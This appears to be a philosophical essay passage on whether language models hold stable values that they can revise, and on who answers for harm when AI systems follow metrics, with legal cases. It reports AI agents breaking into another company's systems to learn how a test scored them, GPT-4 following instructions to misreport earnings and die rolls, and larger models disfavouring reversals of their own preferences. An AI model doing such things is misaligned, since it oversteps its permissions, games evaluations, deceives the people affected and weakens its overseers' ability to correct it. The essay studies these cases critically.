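The deepest change in Koch's scheme occurs when a system revises the criterion by which it judges its own changes. The revision may be blind, or the system's own representation of the criterion may help cause it. Koch finds no uncontroversial example in current AI. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, selects its changes by criteria that people specified. This fits Wang's view that no AI agent can yet change its objectives as people do.

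Koch is almost as cautious about human beings. People come to value different things, but he thinks nobody has demonstrated that a person can represent her ultimate criterion and deliberately revise it. She would need a further criterion to justify the change, which brings back the regress that troubled Frankfurt. People may avoid the worst of this regress because, as Koch suggests, they probably have several criteria that sometimes conflict. A woman can use her sense of fairness to criticise her loyalty, and later soften that sense of fairness out of loyalty. An agent with one goal has no other goal it could use to criticise the first, and the same is true of an agent that has merged its many aims into a single total.

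### Whether language models have stable values

An agent must have values before it can revise them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

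A good fit only describes the choices, but the researchers also found signs that the utilities have some basis inside the models. They could predict the utilities from patterns of internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

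Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B", so it could not say that neither outcome was better. That matters for the paper's finding that GPT-4o (a model OpenAI released in 2024) would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model similar questions about lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they used a five-point scale that included one, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

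Mazeika and colleagues could answer that the neutral reply is only politeness, since they note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. People who deny being prejudiced sometimes discriminate when hiring. But it is equally possible that the forced choice created a preference where there was none. A reply of "no preference" also doesn't settle whether the model treats the lives as equal or as on a par.

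Khan and colleagues also tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on 180 survey questions, changing only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in how people answer. In another test, models rated job applicants' letters that differed in cultural style. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. This makes it harder to learn a model's values by asking it to justify itself, though people's judgements can also shift when they have to explain them.

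More recent studies have not resolved the disagreement. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted, on average, 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. As its title suggests, the paper questions whether such preferences carry over into behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' behaviour much better than their stated preferences did.

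*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered mathematical problems consistently but were less consistent on a subjective task. When researchers asked them five times which emoji belonged with a message, the answers varied for over half of the messages. But a person who has values might also hesitate between two smiling emojis.

### What changes, and who changes it

Models seem to change little during a conversation when nobody is trying to persuade them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with assigned values through a series of conversations, and compared each character's position in its first two conversations with its position over all of them. In the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B, 6.4 per cent of the characters drifted by the stricter of two measures. The bigger shift was between the values researchers assigned and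 those the characters expressed, which tended to emphasise security and survival more.

Retraining can go much further. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and it showed less political bias, even on questions outside its training. They also asked models to evaluate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strongest preferences less favourably. We would expect this from the argument about U and V, although the researchers stress that it does not show models actively resisting change.

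In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could write a new one, try it out in test conversations, adopt it and repeat the process, or declare that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs, the model had to make itself better or happier by its own definition, and in others it had no assigned goal.

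Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always decided to stop. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let another of its runs go on for 101 rounds. In most of every model's runs, the values included clarity, curiosity and honesty, usually from the first prompt. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched any other model's. The models had apparently written down values they already had from training.

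Stroganov also tested whether the rewriting made a difference when the task was to improve. A model answered the same question under an old prompt and under its replacement, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the positions of the answers were reversed.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
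|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A model's claim to have improved its values is weak evidence that it has. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". Most of Opus's successes came from replacing the empty prompt, and later changes by the two Claude models helped about as often as they hurt.

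Gemini-3 Pro came closest to sounding like Taylor's strong evaluator. When Stroganov asked it to make itself happier, it described itself as a Weaver who joined threads. It then rejected this because a tapestry is dead and does not grow, and became a Gardener. Later it found the Gardener too burdened with responsibility. But in one run it became the Gardener four times and the Weaver three times. Someone who keeps returning to an ideal she has rejected may be struggling honestly with it, but she would normally remember why she rejected it.

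None of this reached the deepest level in Koch's scheme. The models rewrote their instructions, but the trained network that judged each new version stayed the same. The study also measured the values stated in the prompts, not whether the models acted on them. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers gave coding agents different value statements, such as one favouring openness and another favouring conservation, and scored their programs on a set of difficult problems. When the agents could edit these statements as they worked, the differences between their scores shrank to about a third of their earlier size. The openness agent did worse than before and the conservation agent did better. Editing the statements therefore affected what the agents built, but the agents may have been drifting back towards habits from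 training rather than finding fault with the values they had been given.

### What a developer tells its model

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The document describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine these values and endorse them as its own. The company invites Claude to question and challenge the document, and wants to know if Claude still disagrees after reflection. Anthropic admits that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right.

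Beth's dean could have appealed to that last thought. If the process that installs a value also installs approval of it, the approval can't show that the value is sound or that the agent has made it her own. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model could review its values and reach conclusions its trainers don't share.

Anthropic also limits what may follow from such a review. There are a few things Claude should never do, even if it cannot answer an argument for doing them. For now, it should also not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, though it may voice disagreement and refuse to take part in what it finds wrong. Claude can therefore argue for a change in its values, but Anthropic decides whether to make one. There are good reasons for this arrangement while nobody can tell a sound revision from a dangerous one. It also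 leaves Anthropic answerable for the values it keeps after hearing an objection.

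## Who answers when a system follows its metric and does harm

Anthropic can explain the values it gives Claude because it wrote them down, but some harms come from priorities that nobody wrote. Suppose the hospital's system, which was rewarded for avoiding complaints, has been allocating beds for a year when the staff discover that it puts patients with few relatives at the back of the queue, and that one of them died waiting. The administrator never asked for this, the engineers didn't expect it, and the system doesn't understand what it did.

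### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in cases like this there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. He starts from how we treat ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells the operator what a machine will do, and an operator who runs it as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no one expects candles to explode and the man had no control over it.

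Learning machines disturb this arrangement because neither party knows exactly what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten the average wait. One day it leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will fall over time, but that doesn't help predict how long one person will wait on a particular morning. The lift also has to try things out to learn, so some of its mistakes are a normal part of how it works, not a sign that anyone built it badly.

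Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming methods change. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect every instruction, but one who trains a neural network can only test it, because what it has learned is spread across many numerical weights. If the network goes on learning after delivery, the tests go out of date. With genetic programming, a method in which programs vary and compete until a good one emerges, the machine in effect writes its own code. Matthias thinks we can't give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work. So we must either blame people for things they could not control, which would be unjust, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

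The hospital's original program leaves no such gap, because an administrator typed in its weights. The system trained on complaints is a better candidate for one. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, and much of the later debate is about whether it is separate.

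### Whoever took the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. On its account, someone is responsible if she helped to cause the outcome, made her own considered decision and knew what she needed to know. Matthias and Sparrow also require that she could still control events once she had set them going. The chapter rejects this requirement with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, decides to drive anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He is responsible even though he had no control of the car when it hit her, because he knew that something like this could happen and took the risk.

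An army officer who arms a child soldier can't control whom the child shoots, but if the child kills civilians, we will blame the officer. On this view, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in much the same position. He doesn't know whether or when it will kill civilians, but he knows, or should have found out, that this is the kind of thing such weapons do.

This seems right about the complaints system. Nobody predicted that it would neglect patients without relatives, but anyone who had briefly considered who complains to hospitals could have guessed that it might. Neither the person who chose complaints as the measure nor the person who decided to use the system for intensive care can reply that the machine made the decision. The first can fairly be asked why they chose that measure, and the second why nobody checked the queue.

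The driver's case is easier than most, though, because driving with uncontrolled epilepsy is reckless. Suppose the hospital had tested its system on ten thousand past cases, found it fairer than the doctors, and reviewed its decisions every week, but the system still failed one patient in a way the tests had missed. The hospital also knowingly took a risk. It must explain that risk to the family and should probably compensate them, but it may have done nothing blameworthy. People are answerable for the risks they knowingly take, but whether they are also to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

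It is also less clear than the chapter suggests which person took the risk. For a self-driving car, the chapter names the occupant as the most obvious person to hold responsible. But the manufacturer knows far more about how the car fails, and the occupant may be asleep in the back because the car was advertised as allowing it. A useful check from Porter and colleagues is that nobody should be given a duty they can't practically perform, such as taking over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. A hospital that asks one nurse to approve four hundred allocations a night gives her a similar duty, because she can be blamed for harm she has no real chance of preventing.

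When several people share the fault, it may be hard to say how much belongs to each. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. The difficulty there was that too many people were responsible, whereas in a responsibility gap no one is. Many supposed responsibility gaps in AI may be cases of many hands.

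The chapter does allow that a real gap could remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether one remains depends on how precisely the harm must be foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that under the law of negligence only the *kind* of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. It adds that so many incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have now been published that anyone who deploys one ought to expect something similar. If so, gaps tend to close with experience, because makers who may have been surprised when a lift first stranded an executive should expect it after several such cases.

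The chapter's last argument is that a responsibility gap would not be so bad. We blame people partly to prevent the harm from happening again, which an engineer can do by repairing the system, and partly to show respect for the victim, which a funeral can do. The point about repair is fair, but the one about funerals is much weaker, because a family may honour someone with a funeral and still want to know why he was at the back of the queue.

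### One choice or a hundred

Even if we agree that a machine acts on somebody's behalf, we may not know whose. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car might stand in for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who decide how every car of that model behaves. Thoma shows that the choice between them matters in practice once risk is involved, although many people assume it makes little difference.

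A rescue centre might have to send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 lives on average, so a program that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Many thoughtful people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Someone who feels this way values each additional life equally but doesn't want to gamble with the one she can be sure of saving.

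Now suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices at once, with the same rule for all of them.

| Rule | Lives saved on average | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain rescue | 100 | None |
| Always take the gamble | 150 | Below 0.5 per cent |

Over a hundred cases, the gamble does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which is about as likely as getting 33 heads or fewer in a hundred coin tosses. A designer who insisted on the certain rescue would give up about fifty lives to avoid that tiny risk. So the cautious choice seems reasonable for one coordinator on one night, but unreasonable as a policy.

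Thoma thinks there is a problem with the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does, because no single way of framing the decision is fair to both. If designers build cautious machines because users would want them, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths that result overall. But it also seems unfair to blame a user when a machine built to take risks lets one person die while trying and failing to save three others.

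The problem is smaller if the designer and the user answer for different decisions. The designer can answer for the rule by showing what it does over a hundred cases, and the user can answer for adopting the machine and for how she supervised it. Neither has to defend the other's decision, much as a nurse can defend following a protocol that she would not have written. But nobody can truthfully tell the dead person's family that someone weighed up this particular rescue and decided to gamble on it, because a programmer did the weighing years earlier, for rescues in general.

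Thoma's calculation also requires the hundred cases to be independent, as she says. Cases handled by machines that run the same software may not be. If one hidden fault decides whether all hundred gambles succeed, the policy has a 50 per cent chance of saving 300 people and a 50 per cent chance of saving none, and the designer faces the coordinator's choice on a much larger scale. The size of the gamble's average advantage matters too. If the gamble had only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, it would still be better on average, by 1.02 lives to 1, but over a hundred rescues it would do worse than the certain option nearly half the time. It would take roughly 27,000 independent rescues before a designer could be 99 per cent sure that the gamble would save more people. A regulator for a whole country might see that many rescues, but one hospital would not.

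A system that maximises its expected score therefore resolves this disagreement in the designer's favour, even though nobody decided that it should. Thoma suggests that where we want machines to act for individual users, we might let those users set how cautious the machines are. That would give users back some control, and therefore some responsibility, but the overall results would be worse.

### Turning the dial to profit

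If people who set a machine's objective are answerable for what follows, it matters how they behave when they set it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They began with a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen, reported the number for each, and earned that many cents. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Nothing stopped participants from reporting a 6 every time, which earned 60 cents.

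In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program report for them. Those who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways. Some wrote a *rule* for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Others chose an *example* for it to learn from, which was a set of honest reports, a set with some cheating or a set of all sixes. The rest set a *goal* by turning a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Its results were nearly the same as those of the first.

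| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant herself | 95 per cent |
| Program, instructed by rule | About 75 per cent |
| Program, instructed by example | About 50 per cent |
| Program, instructed by goal | About 15 per cent |

The last figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Random turning would have made about 14 per cent of people seem honest, and someone who moved the dial a single notch towards profit, which was worth perhaps four cents, counted as a partial cheat. But the participants weren't turning it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial set it to "maximize profit". Random turning would have put only one person in seven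 there. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the totals that people's instructions produced, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

To cheat by setting rules, a person must write down that a 1 should be reported as a 6. With the dial, she only has to ask for more profit, and the program works out which rolls to misreport. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

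Setting a goal plainly changed what people did, but the experiments don't establish that it made them feel less responsible, though that is a natural explanation. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt for the choices made in the task, and found no clear pattern in the answers. Some may have felt just as responsible and cheated anyway. Others may have thought of the dial as part of a game, since the stakes were 25 cents and the researchers had supplied a setting marked "maximize profit".

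Whatever they felt, they had little excuse. Anyone could see, without technical knowledge, that the program could make more than 35 cents only by misreporting the dice. A manager who tells a pricing system to maximise revenue usually finds it harder to predict what the system will do. The press release mentions a ride-hailing algorithm that prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create a shortage and push up fares. Its operators probably never told it to do that, which is why they needed to ask what else it might do to raise revenue.

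Not every experiment on delegation comes out this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more generously through artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Perhaps committing to a strategy in advance helps when everyone gains from cooperation but does harm when one person can gain by cheating. The effect of delegating to a machine seems to depend on the task and on how one gives the instruction.

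### A subordinate who might refuse

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, much as with written rules, and they asked for no more of it from the machine than from the human. So the thought of using a machine doesn't by itself explain the dishonesty in the earlier studies. Having to put the request into words seems to have restrained people about equally in both cases.

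The difference came afterwards, when another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions called for complete cheating, only 42 per cent of them complied, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a second experiment, which asked people to declare earnings subject to a 35 per cent "tax" that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

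The researchers tried adding warnings, but a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair did little to stop three of the four models they tested. They got the best results by ending the user's own instruction with a statement that the model was not permitted to misreport the dice under any circumstances. This is hardly practical, since a person who wants to cheat won't add it. The four models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

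These results bear on who is responsible for a harmful order. In an office, people have to carry out a dishonest instruction, and some of them will refuse, as more than half did here at a cost to themselves. Even at Wells Fargo, where thousands cheated, others complained. If a manager replaces her staff with a system that does what she asks, she loses the people who might have stopped her and has nobody below her to share the blame. The handbook chapter's soldier, who fires because a drone misidentified a target, is less responsible than if he had identified the target himself. But a manager who wanted the cheating and got it is more clearly responsible when a machine carried it out than when her staff did.

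### How the law assigns the burden

Courts and legislatures have had to settle some of these questions without a theory of moral agency. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it, and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt a few hundred dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few seem likely to let a company avoid responsibility for what its own customer service tells people.

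California has removed a similar defence by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability for harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. This comes close to the reply to Matthias, since the law sometimes accepts ignorance as an excuse but doesn't accept autonomy alone.

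The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though courts can help when the technology makes this too difficult. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning after it reaches the market when they judge whether it is defective. Matthias's lift company could no longer defend itself merely by saying that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

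Matthias might call this unjust, since it holds people liable for what they could not control. But a manufacturer can be liable without being to blame, and Matthias himself says society uses insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A manufacturer can buy insurance and include the premium in its price, whereas an injured patient has no such option. But she can't learn from compensation alone whether somebody treated her carelessly, and a compensation scheme that always paid promptly might even make it easier for the company never to ask.

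All three rules assume that someone can trace the harm to a person or a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and some temporary agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The temporary agents no longer exist, and every company involved says its system stayed within the man's instructions. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law needs to tie each action of an AI to a human principal, but that this won't be enough, because an agent that runs for months will make many decisions that no human could have prevented. It proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents, which could hold money and lose it in court. Agents that needed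 the money for their goals would then have a reason to obey the law.

Schlick and Smart could approve of this use of penalties, since it aims only to change future conduct. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) questions whether software should be governed through incentives and penalties at all. It favours limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces by which it reaches other systems, and training it to avoid conflicts of interest as a human agent must. An advantage of such limits is that an identifiable person has to set them. Under the other proposal, a company could lose all its money in court and the family might still find that the only party penalised was a set of programs.

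In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI investigated the break-in, reported it and halted work. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested such models without adequate safeguards. The allegation concerns what the company knew and did beforehand, and nobody seems to have proposed suing the agents.

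### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies have had more time than most to argue about who is responsible when following a metric leads to harm. Their systems typically choose what to show each user by predicting how she will respond. An app might score a video by the chance that she will watch it to the end, plus three times the chance that she will share it. A cookery video with chances of 0.50 and 0.02 scores 0.56. A video of a dangerous dare with chances of 0.60 and 0.10 scores 0.90, so the app shows her the dare. With the same chances, the video would score 0.90 even if she were ten years old and the dare could kill her.

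In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, Nylah Anderson, died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, saying its system had recommended a video of the challenge to her daughter. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post.

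In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived part of the lawsuit against TikTok. Other people had made the videos, but the court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, and that Section 230 doesn't protect companies from liability for that. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a different view in February 2025. The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting had argued that Facebook's ranking helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, even when an algorithm does it to increase engagement, and that Section 230 therefore barred her claim.

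The companies had also benefited from using metrics that took no account of content. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul accused several platforms of aiding the Islamic State by recommending its videos. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the recommendation systems seemed to be "agnostic" about content and matched any video with anyone likely to watch it. That is a sensible reason to deny that the companies helped terrorists on purpose, which is roughly what the claim required.

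It is a much weaker defence against a charge of carelessness. If a ranking system takes no account of whether a video might kill a child, that is because its designers left that out. They could have included it, or kept such videos away from children altogether. Nylah Anderson's mother did not need to show that anyone at TikTok wanted her daughter to see the challenge. The Third Circuit's ruling meant that TikTok could not end the whole case by pointing out that somebody else had made the video, though it did not establish that the company was at fault.
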